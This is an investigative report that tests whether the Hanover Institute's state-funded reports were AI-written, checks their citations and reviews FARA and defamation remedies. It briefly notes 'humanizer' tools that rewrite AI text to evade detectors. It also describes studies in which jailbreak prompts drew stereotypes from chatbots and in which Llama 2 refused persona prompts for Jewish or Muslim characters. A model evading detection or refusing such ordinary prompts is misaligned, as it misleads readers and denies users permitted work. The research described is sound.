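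GPTZero labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and assigns that label a low, medium or high confidence level, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). The confidence level does not measure how much of the text came from AI.

### How often they are wrong

The error that matters most here is the false positive, where a detector labels human writing as AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested GPTZero, Pangram and a third commercial detector on several kinds of writing, including news, novels and résumés. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* reports that all three had false positive rates below 1%. GPTZero missed up to about 2% of the AI texts, and Pangram missed between 2% and 4%.

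Later studies found similarly low false positive rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram each classified 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models without a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram on 20,100 ordinary web pages collected early enough to serve as a human baseline, and Pangram flagged only two. That test used Pangram 4, and 404 Media doesn't state which version it used.

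The false positive rate also depends on which labels are counted. The study of admissions essays found very few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the "AI" label. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" and accepted lower confidence levels. Responsible Statecraft's results for 11 of its 12 articles met the stricter standard.

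The two detectors do not always agree. The newspaper study ran 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human through GPTZero, counting "Mixed" as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI. Either GPTZero misses a good deal of AI text in newspapers or Pangram flags too much. But Pangram had also flagged 392 of the 402 articles that GPTZero flagged.

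Hanover's formulaic prose is a better reason for doubt. Its reports are full of academic vocabulary and long words, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that scores from both detectors tend to rise with the share of each. The correlations were only about 0.3, so each feature accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores. Hanover also uses many numbers, which were associated with slightly lower scores. A higher score may still fall below the threshold for an "AI" label, so it is not necessarily a false positive.

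AI editing is harder to rule out. If a researcher wrote a rough draft of a Hanover report and had a chatbot rewrite it, GPTZero might well label the result AI. Peer review has the same problem. A rule that lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI, but not generate them, needs a detector that can tell the two apart, and according to the 2026 paper on peer reviews, such rules cannot be enforced at present.

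Programs called "humanizers" rewrite AI text so that detectors will miss it. In the academic-integrity study, most of Pangram's high scores disappeared after humanization, but Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well against such tools. Hanover's publisher either did not try to disguise the texts this way or did it badly.

### What samples of 12 and three can show

If Responsible Statecraft's sample was random and GPTZero was right about all 12 reports, AI wrote most of the 124 in the Guardian's count. The sample is too small to show that AI wrote all of them. If people had written 26 of the 124, a random sample of 12 would still have included none of those 26 about one time in 20.

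Reports dated June are the most likely exceptions, because somebody may have had more time to write them. At least 11 reports, including some of the original studies, are dated 25 or 26 June. If all 11 are among the 124, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 31% of the time.

404 Media's sample of three reports shows much less. Even if people had written half of the reports, three picked at random would all be AI-written about 12% of the time. The test is useful mainly because it used a different detector and got the same result.

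If people had written all 12 of Responsible Statecraft's articles, and GPTZero wrongly flagged one human text in 100, the chance of it flagging all 12 would be negligible. But that calculation assumes the errors are independent. The reports closely resemble each other, so a detector that mistook their house style for AI writing once could do so every time. Pangram's matching results make this less likely, as do the very low error rates on ordinary web pages, many of which are also formulaic. AI very probably produced most of the wording in most of the reports.

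### Signs in the filed copies

Some evidence does not depend on a detector. Four of the copies that Piro filed with the Justice Department open with the words "Anyone who has": the report on racial bias in chatbots, and the Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026), *What Is Zionism?* (2026) and *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026).

The endings are just as alike. Four reports begin their conclusions with a question that starts with "So" and end on a question that the evidence supposedly cannot answer. They are the reports on the Rothschilds and on YouTube explainers, and Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026) and *Does Israel's Government Promote a Jewish Supremacist Agenda?* (2026). The Rothschild report calls its final question "not a question the data can close", and the foreign funding report uses the phrase "the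 question the data opens and does not close".

Whoever produced these reports evidently used a template. It could have been a prompt for a language model or a style guide for people, though people would probably vary their first and last sentences more.

The spelling is less uniform. The report on the alleged supremacist agenda, dated 7 August with no earlier date, has British spellings such as "authorise", "analysed" and "labelled". The foreign-funding report, dated 26 June, has the American "labeled". The difference could come from a second writer, a different model or a different prompt.

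### How many writers the pace would need

The Guardian's totals average about 62,000 words and 14 reports a day over nine days. On 12 and 13 August the site published an average of 177,000 words a day. According to the Jerusalem Post, it published more than 30 data reports on each of those two days.

A writer who researched and finished 1,000 words a day would complete an average Hanover report in four and a half days. That is a fast pace for work with original data and dozens of citations. At that pace, the number of writers needed would depend on when they started.

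| Period for writing all 560,000 words | Days | Words per day | Writers at 1,000 words a day | Writers at 2,000 words a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 14 August, including the weekend | 9 | 62,000 | 62 | 31 |
| 20 July to 14 August, weekdays | 20 | 28,000 | 28 | 14 |
| 3 June to 14 August, weekdays | 53 | 10,600 | 11 | 5 |

The second period starts on the date The Jerusalem Post gives for Havas's order for written content. The third starts the day after Piro, Inc. registered. When it registered, Piro declared that it had not yet prepared any informational materials for its client. If that was accurate, drafting for LaPam could not have begun much before the registration, although Piro could have written sample reports on its own account.

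The June and July dates are the main evidence for early drafts. Ten of the 25 items that Piro filed on 7 August are originally dated between 25 June and 7 July. One of them is Hanover Institute's *Two National Counts of Antisemitism Differ Fivefold. What Explains the Gap?* (2026), dated 30 June. If the dates are genuine, some of the work was finished well before August. But they also put at least 11 reports on two consecutive days, just over three weeks after Piro said it had prepared nothing. So the early dates spread the work over a longer period, but they don't make it look much more like the output of a small human staff.

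The table's lowest estimate, five writers, happens to match the number of people known to have registered for Piro's Israeli work. To produce the reports by themselves, each of the five would have had to finish 2,000 words every weekday from early June and do nothing else for the client. But two of them registered after early June, one of them after the Guardian's count had ended.

The known budget isn't evidence of a larger staff either. At 1,000 words a day, one person would need 560 days to write 560,000 words. If the whole $100,000 order had gone to writers, they would have earned less than $180 per day of work, with nothing left for editing, the website or Piro's own fee. Piro could have paid more from its larger April order, but most of that money was for video.

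People could still have written the reports. The staff of a large newspaper could write as much in the same time, and freelancers might have worked for low pay. But there is no trace of such a workforce, and one person with a language model could have drafted the reports in days.

### Writing, researching, editing and approving

Even if a model wrote the prose, a person could have gathered the evidence and chosen the argument. The detector tests measure wording, so they cannot show whether a person or a model chose the sources.

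The reports disclose some use of AI in the research. For the YouTube study, the Hanover Institute used an unnamed "frontier-model" to judge who the videos named as responsible for violence and to find contested claims. For the Rothschild report, it had a model sort Reddit posts by whether they affirmed the conspiracy theory. A second check downgraded 12 of the 88 posts the model had first counted as affirming it. The report calls this check adversarial but does not specify whether a person or another model carried it out. These disclosures cover the coding of data, and neither report's methods section explains who or what wrote the text.

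The clearest claims of human work are in the YouTube study and the study comparing a conspiracy theory in search results and an online community, which both mention checks by hand. Somebody may well have made those checks, but the reports do not name anyone who could confirm it. The foreign-funding report relied on decisions about which 20 universities to include and how to count arrests from news stories. Either a researcher or an AI agent with web access could have made those decisions.

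The Hanover Institute report on the alleged supremacist agenda marks two studies as "abstract-sourced", which presumably means that whoever used them had read only the abstracts. The label is a useful warning to readers, but it is little help in determining whether a person or an AI did the reading, since busy people rely on abstracts too.

There is less evidence of careful editing. The ten filed reports dated June or July all have the same update date, 6 August, which looks more like a bulk change to the site than ten separate revisions. 404 Media found some passages close to nonsense, including the sentence "The reframe is the denominator." A careful editor would probably have queried that sentence and would surely have noticed so many identical openings.

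Approving the reports would have taken much less work than writing them. At 240 words a minute, reading all 124 would take about 39 hours, or one full working week. The 73 reports from 12 and 13 August would take about 25 hours, so two people could have read them all once in two long days. They would not have had time to open the sources and check the figures unless they had received the drafts earlier.

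A person who chose the questions, directed the software and read the results could fairly be called a researcher, even if AI wrote every sentence. The About page's mention of researchers may therefore be accurate. The public record does not identify anyone in that role or show how many people held it.

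## Whether the findings stand on their sources

AI-written text can be accurate, so the detector results do not settle whether the Hanover reports are reliable. The institute asks readers to judge each finding by its sources, and most of those sources are real and easy to look up. In its report on racial bias in chatbots, nearly every figure appears in the paper it comes from. But the institute misdescribes what several of those figures measure, and the report's leading claim is wrong.

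### Phrases and citations that recur

In 20 of the 124 reports, according to the Guardian counts that Wullman relays, the response to an accusation such as genocide or apartheid is that no court has issued a final verdict. This helps a reader judge whether Israel is legally guilty, since genocide has a legal definition that includes intent, and human rights organizations are not courts. It is much less useful for judging what happened, because international courts take years and the evidence is no weaker while they deliberate. The statement can also be true but omit relevant findings. In an advisory opinion of July 2024, the International Court of Justice found Israel in breach of the treaty article on racial segregation and apartheid, without specifying which of the two it meant. An advisory opinion is not a verdict, but this one is relevant to the apartheid accusation.

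A report on whether Israel had a policy of starvation in Gaza describes six documents from five organizations as "a count of assertions" and argues that a seventh would not turn them into "an adjudicated finding", according to a passage quoted by 404 Media. This is correct about law but mostly wrong about evidence, because a conclusion is more likely to be true if several investigators reach it separately. The argument would work for evidence only if the organizations had all relied on the same information, which is possible but needs to be shown.

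Elsewhere, the institute accepts agreement between sources as evidence. *Two National Counts of Antisemitism Differ Fivefold* (2026) compares figures from the FBI and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organization that tracks antisemitism. For 2024 the FBI recorded 178 anti-Jewish assaults and the ADL 196. No court had ruled on those counts either, but the report calls their convergence "the finding worth holding onto", while cautioning that this is not a validation study.

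Another phrase, "a party to the events", appears in 55 reports as a label for whoever supplied figures on casualties or humanitarian aid. The label signals that the supplier has an interest in the number, and the reports apply it to Israeli as well as Palestinian figures. It is fair when nobody has checked either side's numbers. Otherwise it is too blunt, because one party may have a better record of accuracy than the other, and outsiders may have confirmed some of the figures. It also applies more often to Palestinian figures, because Palestinian authorities produce most of the counts of deaths in Gaza. The Hanover reports deserve the same label, given the institute's Israeli government funding.

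The 88 reports that use the 2022 study of Facebook comments cite it 454 times by the Guardian's count, or about five times each. According to the Hanover Institute report on antisemitism after conflict, the researchers coded 4,500 comments from the Facebook pages of leading British, French and German media outlets, 1,500 per country, reacting to the fighting between Israel and the Palestinians in May 2021. They classed 26.9% of the British comments as antisemitic, 13.6% of the German ones and 12.6% of the French ones.

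This study is an obvious source for a report on online comments in wartime, and citing it several times in one text is normal. It appears nine times in the institute's report on anti-Zionism, counting charts and the bibliography. But the study is about Europeans reacting to one event, while the institute's stated subject is antisemitism in the United States, and it is hard to see what the study adds to a report on land or food supplies. Responsible Statecraft noticed that many of the institute's reports end by linking their topic to rising antisemitism, often citing the same studies. That probably explains why the Facebook study appears in so many of them. Someone who reads five reports could think that five separate bodies of evidence agree. A chatbot drawing on several Hanover pages could make the same mistake.

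### The report on racial bias in chatbots

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy report on racial bias does not link to its five sources but gives an identifier for each, so a reader can find them quickly. It opens with a test in which researchers used specially written prompts to try to draw biased answers from six AI models. The report gives success rates from 0% to 76% for individual models and an average of 75.7%.

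An average can be that close to the maximum only if nearly all the values are close to it too. Further down, the report lists the six results as 0%, 37.6%, 61.4%, 64%, 69% and 76%, which average about 51%. The opening sentence combines the range for one category, which the report calls antisemitic content, with the average for all eight categories in the study.

*Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs* (Saeed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) measured how often prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards drew out stereotypes. The right-hand column below averages the study's results for each model.

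| Model | Success rate, "Anti-Semitism" category | Average success rate, all eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 61.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| **Average of all six** | **51.3%** | **64.6%** |
| **Average without Claude** | **61.6%** | **75.7%** |

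The 75.7% is therefore the average for five models, excluding Claude. Part of this mistake comes from the paper, where Saeed and colleagues describe 75.7% as the average for all models, although their results contradict this. The Hanover report copies that error and then attaches the figure to a range for a single category. The correct range is about 9% to 79%, with an average of 65%.

The label "antisemitic content" is a much worse error. Saeed and colleagues were studying stereotypes about Arabs, and their "Anti-Semitism" category covers the stereotype that Arabs are inherently antisemitic. About three in four attempts (76%) got the smaller Llama model to amplify that stereotype. The Hanover report presents this figure as the rate at which the model produced antisemitic content, which the paper did not measure. The error appears in the report's key findings, a chart, the conclusion and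 the frequently asked questions.

The Hanover report omits the paper's main finding. In a separate test, Saeed and colleagues gave the models negative themes and asked whether each better fitted Arabs or Westerners. On average the models chose Arabs 43% of the time and Westerners 22%, and otherwise declined to choose. This is fairly direct evidence of ethnic bias, yet the report, whose title is a question about racial bias, says there is no cleaner figure for race on its own. The word "Arab" appears in the report only once, in the bibliography, as part of the paper's subtitle.

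The paper also has weaknesses that the Hanover report could have mentioned. The researchers ran each prompt only once per model, and two of the three language models they used to grade the answers were also being tested.

The report's largest numbers come from an audit that "probed 10 chatbots" and drew at least one toxic response in 70,477 of 75,960 attempts. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues, 2023) did collect responses from ten models, but all 75,960 attempts were on one of them, Google's PaLM 2. The total is 1,266 national, ethnic and religious groups multiplied by two opening statements and 30 combinations of settings. The researchers also set PaLM 2's safety filters to their weakest level, which blocks only the content rated most harmful.

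Dutta and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and found that both resisted the test. Google strengthened PaLM 2's safeguards after hearing about the results. The Hanover report omits both facts, so a reader would reasonably conclude that chatbots in general fail this test 93% of the time.

The report first gives another of the audit's figures correctly, then distorts it. Dutta and colleagues looked at 10,484 responses that contained the word "Holocaust" and found that 94.9% misrepresented the Holocaust, either by denying it or by blaming Jews for it. The body of the Hanover report mentions both kinds, but its conclusion refers to "the Holocaust denial that 94.9% of those Holocaust-touching responses reproduced", as if all of them had been denials.

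The report also says a model declined 56% of "ordinary prompts about Jewish people". The figure comes from *Divine LLaMAs*, in which Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a person of a given religion and name the main emotion that person would feel about an event, such as a grandmother's death. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 56% of the time when the person was Jewish. Refusing to play a Jewish character is odd and possibly harmful, and the researchers describe it as stigmatizing. But the prompts were not really about Jewish people, and none asked about Jewish life, so the Hanover report has no basis for its closing image of someone "whose ordinary question about Jewish life met a refusal 56% of the time".

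The same model refused 32% of the time when the person was Muslim, the second-highest rate and well above the rest, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identify both groups as the ones the model stigmatizes. The Hanover report leaves out the Muslim figure. It acknowledges that a newer Llama model hardly ever refused, but omits that the same was true of GPT-4o and Mistral.

The image figures are accurate. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, examined 66 AI-generated images associated with the forum 4chan and found racist content in 19 (28.8%) and antisemitic content in 19. The Hanover report gives the sample size and notes that users were deliberately making such pictures. It does not mention that Gaba and De Cristofaro gathered most of their original collection from an X account that reposts 4chan material, and whoever runs it presumably picks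 the more striking images. The figures do not support the report's heading, that AI image generators "reproduce the same stereotypes". The study shows what some users chose to make and share, and they could have made such images with an unbiased generator.

The only evidence about ordinary use comes from a 2026 study in which a model rated fictional characters with Jewish names as more privileged, more dominant and less likable. It is the only one of the racial-bias report's five sources that the report does not label a preprint. The Hanover Institute's report on Zionism labels the same study "abstract-sourced", but the racial-bias report does not. The Zionism report also mentions that the model rated these characters as more competent.

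The report describes its evidence as tests of "today's leading AI chatbots" and claims to use only work on "current-generation systems". Google released PaLM 2 and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and the models in the stress test date from 2023 and 2024, so all of them were old by the summer of 2026. The report's opening conflicts with its own sound warning that a figure for last year's model does not predict this year's.

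The Hanover Institute for Public Policy had more recently tested ChatGPT with questions about the Rothschild family, and ChatGPT rejected the antisemitic conspiracy theory every time. The test covered one chatbot and one theory, so it could not have settled whether chatbots are biased. But it measured how a chatbot answers plain questions, and the racial-bias report describes such evidence as scarce. The publisher updated both pages on 6 August without adding the test.

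Some of these errors, such as the impossible average, look like carelessness. The omissions are more consistent. The papers on stereotypes, toxicity and religion all contain findings about Arabs or Muslims, and the report uses none of them. The institute's stated focus on antisemitism could explain this, but the report's title implies a broader scope. Readers would believe that the research found mainly bias against Jews, when one of the papers is about bias against Arabs.

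### The report on anti-Zionism

The Hanover Institute report on whether anti-Zionism is antisemitism is better work. It states in its subtitle, opening and conclusion that research does not settle the question. It distinguishes prejudice against a people from a political position about a state. It also includes results that complicate the usual arguments, such as the finding that Democrats expressed less antisemitism than Republicans but stronger anti-Israel attitudes. Gizmodo's summary, that the reports try to suggest anti-Zionism and antisemitism are the same, overstates this report's conclusion. The report's problems are in how it uses its main figures.

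The most prominent example is the subtitle, "A mediation model explains over 55% of anti-Israel attitudes." The first paragraph has the more accurate version, in which the model accounts for 55% of the *variance* in those attitudes. Variance measures how much people's answers differ from one another, so the model can predict a little over half of those differences from answers to other survey questions. A hurried reader could easily take the subtitle to mean that antisemitism causes 55% of anti-Israel feeling, which is not what the figure means. The same subtitle appears on other Hanover pages that link to the report.

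The 55% figure is also less surprising than it looks. The model connects antisemitism to anti-Israel attitudes through belief in conspiracies involving Israel and Zionists. People who believe that Israel is behind a conspiracy will probably dislike Israel whatever they think of Jews, so some of the 55% may reflect an overlap between two similar sets of questions about Israel. Checking how much would require the full study, but the bibliography marks it "abstract-sourced", a label it gives to six of the 11 sources. The body of the report describes the study only as "peer-reviewed", while the institute's report on Zionism puts the warning next to the number.

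A second claim, in the conclusion, is that antisemitic language about Israel climbs "sharply around conflict events". The report's evidence is a rise from 13.1% to 26.9%. The lower figure comes from tweets containing the word "Israel" between January and August 2020. The higher one is the British result from the Facebook study, so the two differ in platform, year, population and research team. The German and French results were 13.6% and 12.6%, and using either instead of the British one would have shown almost no change from the 2020 figure.

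The report gives the German and French numbers earlier and warns that such shares vary with the sample. It also avoids a strict comparison between two results from the Twitter study because they cover different periods. The conclusion omits this caution, and the frequently asked questions go further, stating that conflict events "raise the measured share sharply". This is a causal claim, which the report's own list of limitations rules out. Conflict may well have this effect, but it cannot be inferred from these two numbers.

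The evidence is also partly circular. Both content studies used the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, which counts denying Jews the right to self-determination as antisemitic. Many anti-Zionists oppose a Jewish state, so this definition classifies some anti-Zionist statements as antisemitic before any are counted. The Facebook study's coding scheme also includes comparing Israel to apartheid South Africa among its 57 stereotypes and themes. The report explains that the definition is contested and that another one could give different results. Showing a result under another definition would have been more helpful, if any study had produced one.

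The report on anti-Zionism also fails to disclose that the Campaign Against Antisemitism, a British campaign group, paid for the data collection in a survey it uses on antisemitism and coronavirus conspiracy theories. The institute's report on Zionism, which has the same original date and uses the same survey, does disclose this. A publisher that asks to be judged by its sources should disclose the funding each time it uses the survey, even though the funding does not make the survey wrong.

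Both reports cite a poll in which 10% of voters aged 18 to 34 agreed with all three antisemitic statements they were shown, compared with 2% of those 65 and older. Only the Zionism report mentions that two-thirds of all voters rejected every statement.

The site is less careful about anti-Zionism elsewhere. "Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?", another Hanover Institute report, tracks 18 search terms. Its chart of "antisemitism-driving search terms" includes "anti-Zionism", "israel genocide" and "free palestine" along with "holocaust denial" and "blood libel". The text explains that the terms could plausibly fuel antisemitism, and that a person searching for one may be a student or a journalist. But the title and chart present anti-Zionism as antisemitic, which the other report calls unsettled, and a chatbot or a hurried reader is more likely to pick up the title than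 the explanation.

### Reports that do not suit the Israeli government

Some reports reach conclusions that the Israeli government would not have chosen. The clearest example is the report on foreign funding of American universities. Prime Minister Netanyahu told Breitbart in 2025 that Qataris and Europeans had spent billions at American universities on vilifying Israel and Jews. Hanover compared records of foreign funding, protest arrests and antisemitic incidents at 20 campuses and, in a passage quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called the foreign-funding explanation "weak and full of exceptions". Twenty campuses are too few to rule out an effect, but the report still contradicts Netanyahu's public position.

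The answer on anti-Zionism also departs from the position of Netanyahu and other Israeli leaders, who have often described anti-Zionism as a form of antisemitism. The report on whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral is harder to classify. According to Responsible Statecraft, it cites a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews agreed that the army was. That is a weak endorsement from the army's own public, and it is poor evidence on the question in the title because the poll measures Israelis' opinion of the army rather than the army's conduct.

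The Hanover Institute study of YouTube explainers found essentially no antisemitic tropes in the narration of the 36 videos, although it judged that more of their contested statements favoured the Palestinian side. It also counted 206 sentences that named Israel as responsible for violence and 198 that named a Palestinian or Hamas actor. A publisher determined to portray popular coverage as prejudiced could have left those results out.

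The comparison of FBI and ADL figures is probably the fairest of the filed reports. It relies mainly on official records and explains why the ADL's total of 9,354 incidents in 2024 was almost five times the FBI's 1,938. Since October 2023 the ADL has counted some expressions of opposition to Zionism as antisemitic incidents, which by its own account added 1,350 incidents, about 15%, to its 2023 total. The report includes critics' objection that this confuses hostility to Israel with hostility to Jews and inflates the numbers.

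The Hanover Institute report on antisemitism after conflict cites the ADL's count as evidence of a 344% rise over five years. It warns that the number depends on the ADL's own classification, but neither its discussion of the count nor its list of limitations mentions that the classification changed during those years. If the change also added 15% in 2024, the rise under the old method would be about 280%. The omission therefore exaggerates the increase, which would still be very large.

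## Who answers for the reports

A reader who finds a mistake in a Hanover report, such as the mislabelled figures on racial bias, may want to know who is responsible. The institute says on its About page, "Accountability for the material is not anonymous." Gizmodo put that sentence under its headline and added that the group was making the claim "about its anonymous articles". In a longer passage quoted by 404 Media, the institute explains that the footer and the Justice Department's register both name "the registrant responsible for distributing" the material, and that the register holds a copy of each report.

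Readers can identify Piro as responsible for distributing the reports, and Piro has to explain the distribution, correct it, and faces a penalty if something is wrong with it. Readers can only partly identify who is responsible for the content, and there is almost no answer to who has to explain it, correct it or face a penalty for errors.

### What Rosenberg swore to

Piro, Inc. gave the Justice Department an office address on Fifth Avenue in New York and listed Daniel Rosenberg as its "responsible individual". On the registration form, that term means an officer, director or partner of the company, so the listing does not establish that Rosenberg edits what Piro distributes.

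The reports are unsigned, but the U.S. Justice Department may be able to find out who wrote them. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, registrants must keep records of the names and addresses of all their employees and agents, and department and FBI officials may inspect those records. If Piro's staff or subcontractors wrote the reports, their names should be in its files.

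Rosenberg signed the registration statement and its two exhibits under penalty of perjury, affirming in each that he had read the information "set forth in this statement" and that it was true and accurate to the best of his knowledge and belief. The oath covers facts such as Piro's ownership, its client and the money it had received, but it cannot cover the Hanover reports, because Piro filed the first of them on 7 August, 66 days after it registered.

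Nobody swore to the copies either. The Hanover Institute report on search trends, for example, reached the department as a printout of the web page, with receipt stamps but no signature or declaration. Rosenberg could face prosecution if he had knowingly misstated Piro's ownership, but misreading a study in a Hanover report would not violate an oath.

According to a note on the registration form, a majority of a company's officers or directors must sign it unless the company has authorized someone by power of attorney. Piro listed two people, but only Rosenberg signed, so Timothy Piper presumably authorized him.

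The department's guidance warns that accepting a filing is not an endorsement of its accuracy, and that FARA "does not limit or regulate the content of speech or messaging". But it is a crime under FARA to willfully make a false statement of material fact in a document filed with the Attorney General, and a prosecutor could argue that a filed report is such a document. The prosecutor would have to prove that someone knew the statement was false, and this use of the law would be hard to reconcile with the department's guidance and the constitutional protection of speech.

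### FARA's penalties and how the government enforces them

FARA's penalties mostly concern disclosure.

| Breach | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|
| Willfully failing to register or to file copies of material, or willfully making a false statement in a filing | Five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Willfully failing to label material properly | Six months in prison and a $5,000 fine |
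| Registering late or incompletely, even without willfulness | A court order to comply, or a ban on acting for the client |

Only the government can use these powers. A reader whom a report misled, or a researcher whose work it misdescribed, cannot sue under FARA.

Proving that someone acted "willfully" is hard. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, explains that the offender must have known that the law prohibited the conduct. A criminal case over the position of Hanover's footer at the bottom of the page would be very weak, because the footer closely follows the department's suggested wording. Prosecutors could build a stronger case on missing or late copies of the reports, but they would still have to show that Piro knew it was breaking the law.

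They have also been told to bring fewer cases. In February 2025, Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, limited criminal charges under FARA to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the department's FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) describes the change as part of a shift of resources towards illegal immigration, organized crime and drugs. The department also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Piro registered openly and labelled its material, so its conduct does not closely resemble espionage.

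Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. That August, the government cited Bondi's memo when it dropped charges against Henry Cuellar, a Texas congressman, under a related law that bars public officials from acting as foreign agents. But prosecutors plan to retry Linda Sun, a former New York State official accused of acting for China, after a jury failed to agree on a verdict in December 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate FARA offences, but by May 2026 this had led to no prosecutions.

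Civil enforcement is more plausible, since the memo encouraged it. The department could write to Piro about the footer or about missing copies, and go to court if Piro did nothing. No public sign shows that it has done so, but this is weak evidence of inaction because the FARA Unit keeps its investigations confidential.

The department may have limited time for a civil case. In the 2024 case *Attorney General v. Wynn*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agent's duty to register ends when the work for the foreign client ends. Wynn had never registered, and the ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. But the ruling would help Piro if the department demanded better filings only after the contract ended. Prosecutors have five years from the agent's last act for the client to bring criminal charges. If Piro's work for LaPam had ended in September 2026, they could bring a case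 until September 2031, more than two years into the next presidential term.

Saul Ewing expects the current administration to scrutinize think tanks and universities with foreign backing more closely, and notes that several states have passed their own versions of FARA. Such scrutiny most threatens organizations that hide their backers, but Hanover could comply fully with these laws and still publish false figures.

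### Defamation

People and companies can sue without waiting for the government if a report damages their reputation. US defamation law requires them to show that the report made a false factual statement about them. Public figures must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Most Hanover reports discuss states, large groups and published studies. Courts rarely let one member of a large group sue over a statement about the whole group. Scholars usually have no claim when a report misdescribes their papers, unless the mistake makes them look dishonest or incompetent.

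Meta has a slightly better legal claim than most. The report on racial bias says that one of Meta's Llama models produced antisemitic content 76% of the time, but the cited study did not measure that. A lawsuit is still very unlikely. Meta would have to show that the error was worse than a careless reading, and probably that it lost money as a result.

Piro would be the obvious defendant. American law is more lenient towards someone who distributes another person's work, as a bookshop does, than towards its publisher. The footer and the About page describe Piro's role as distribution. The footer's wording comes from the Justice Department, so Piro did not choose it to avoid liability. A distributor defence would probably fail if Piro's own staff or subcontractors produced the reports. A court could also order Piro to name the authors if the plaintiff had a strong enough case.

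The Israeli government would be much harder to sue, because US law largely protects foreign governments from libel claims. Wullman reports that the site's terms of use do not specify which state's law applies. The terms would matter less, because they concern the site's users, and someone suing over damage to their reputation may never have agreed to them.

### Corrections

For an ordinary mistake, a correction is a more realistic remedy than a lawsuit, but FARA does not require corrections. Under U.S. Department of Justice guidance, registrants may distribute "the content of their choosing" as long as they label it.

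The filed pages link to "Contact", where readers can write to the institute, and "Mission & Standards", where a corrections policy would naturally appear. No press account of the site mentions such a policy, and the institute is not known to have corrected a finding.

The Hanover Institute page on search trends is dated 26 June and marked "Updated August 6, 2026", with no explanation of what changed. Readers can't tell whether the publisher changed a figure that day or only added the footer.

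The institute has explained why it no longer calls itself independent, nonpartisan or neutral, which is the closest thing to a correction. No one has reported that it has withdrawn a figure in the same way.

Filing does help readers notice silent changes, because the department stamps each copy with the date and time of receipt and anyone can compare it with the live page. The racial-bias report would be a good test, because its main error is prominent and readers can confirm it from the cited paper. If the publisher fixed the page without notice, the filed copy would still show the old figures.

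Piro's client, Havas, may be the only party with a legal right to demand corrections. The Jerusalem Post reports that the July order required the content to be accurate. If that order covers the Hanover reports, Havas could complain that a report with wrong figures was not what it had agreed to buy. But it has little reason to complain about errors that suit the Israeli government.

### The claim that the funder stays out

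According to AIthropology Lab, the institute also says that its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions before publication. If that is true, Israel is responsible for funding the reports, and the people who wrote and published them for everything else.

The best available version of the claim is this Hebrew paraphrase, and the exact English wording matters because "funder" could mean LaPam, the Foreign Ministry or Havas. If it means only LaPam, the claim could be true even if the ministry had picked every topic. If the original covers only the period "before publication", the client could still ask for changes afterwards.

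Piro's statement to the U.S. Department of Justice that it might try to influence the American public does not contradict the claim. A government can pay for sympathetic research in the hope of influencing the public without ever looking at a draft. Registration under FARA does not prove that Israel controls the content either, because the law covers people who act at a foreign client's request as well as those who act under its direction.

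The filings make it hard to describe the reports as academic work that Israel merely supports. FARA exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not if it includes political activities, and Piro declared that its work would include them. Piro also reported no activity "on its own behalf" that would benefit its client, so by that account, anything it does to promote Israel is done for LaPam.

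The work orders are the strongest evidence against the claim, particularly the July order, under which the client and the ministry were to identify subjects. The institute could reply that the client and the ministry named only broad subjects, such as antisemitism, and left the researchers to choose the questions. The April order also provided for review and approval, at least of the videos. If Havas and LaPam had the right to approve a 30-second video, they probably also had the right to approve half a million words on genocide, starvation and apartheid.

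Evidence that would settle the matter probably exists. Registrants must keep all their correspondence about the work, with clients and everyone else, until three years after the registration ends. A list of topics from the ministry, or a draft returned with comments, would refute the claim. Confirming it would be harder, because an official can ask for a change by telephone. The best confirmation would be a full set of messages from commission to publication, backed by statements from the researchers. Officials could inspect the messages, a court could order Piro to produce them, or Piro could publish them itself.

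Even if the claim is true, it is only slightly reassuring, because a contractor hoping for another order would know without being told which conclusions the client would welcome.

### Unanswered questions

Some questions about the reports need an answer from whoever made them. The institute says its reports include their underlying data, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Hanover Institute report on search trends finds that Americans searched more for 15 of 18 terms than they had a year earlier, but it names only 13 of the 18. Readers can look up search trends on Google, but they cannot check the main result without the other five terms. The report calls its list of terms "curated", so somebody chose them.

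The same report presents its figures as the "first reading" of a continuing record, but it is unclear who would collect later figures once the contract ends.

The institute also told The Jerusalem Post's readers that it leaves out names because the reports follow a common institutional standard. It has not named an editor, although such a standard would make it easier for one editor to answer for all the reports, since the editor would not have to defend each researcher's personal judgement.

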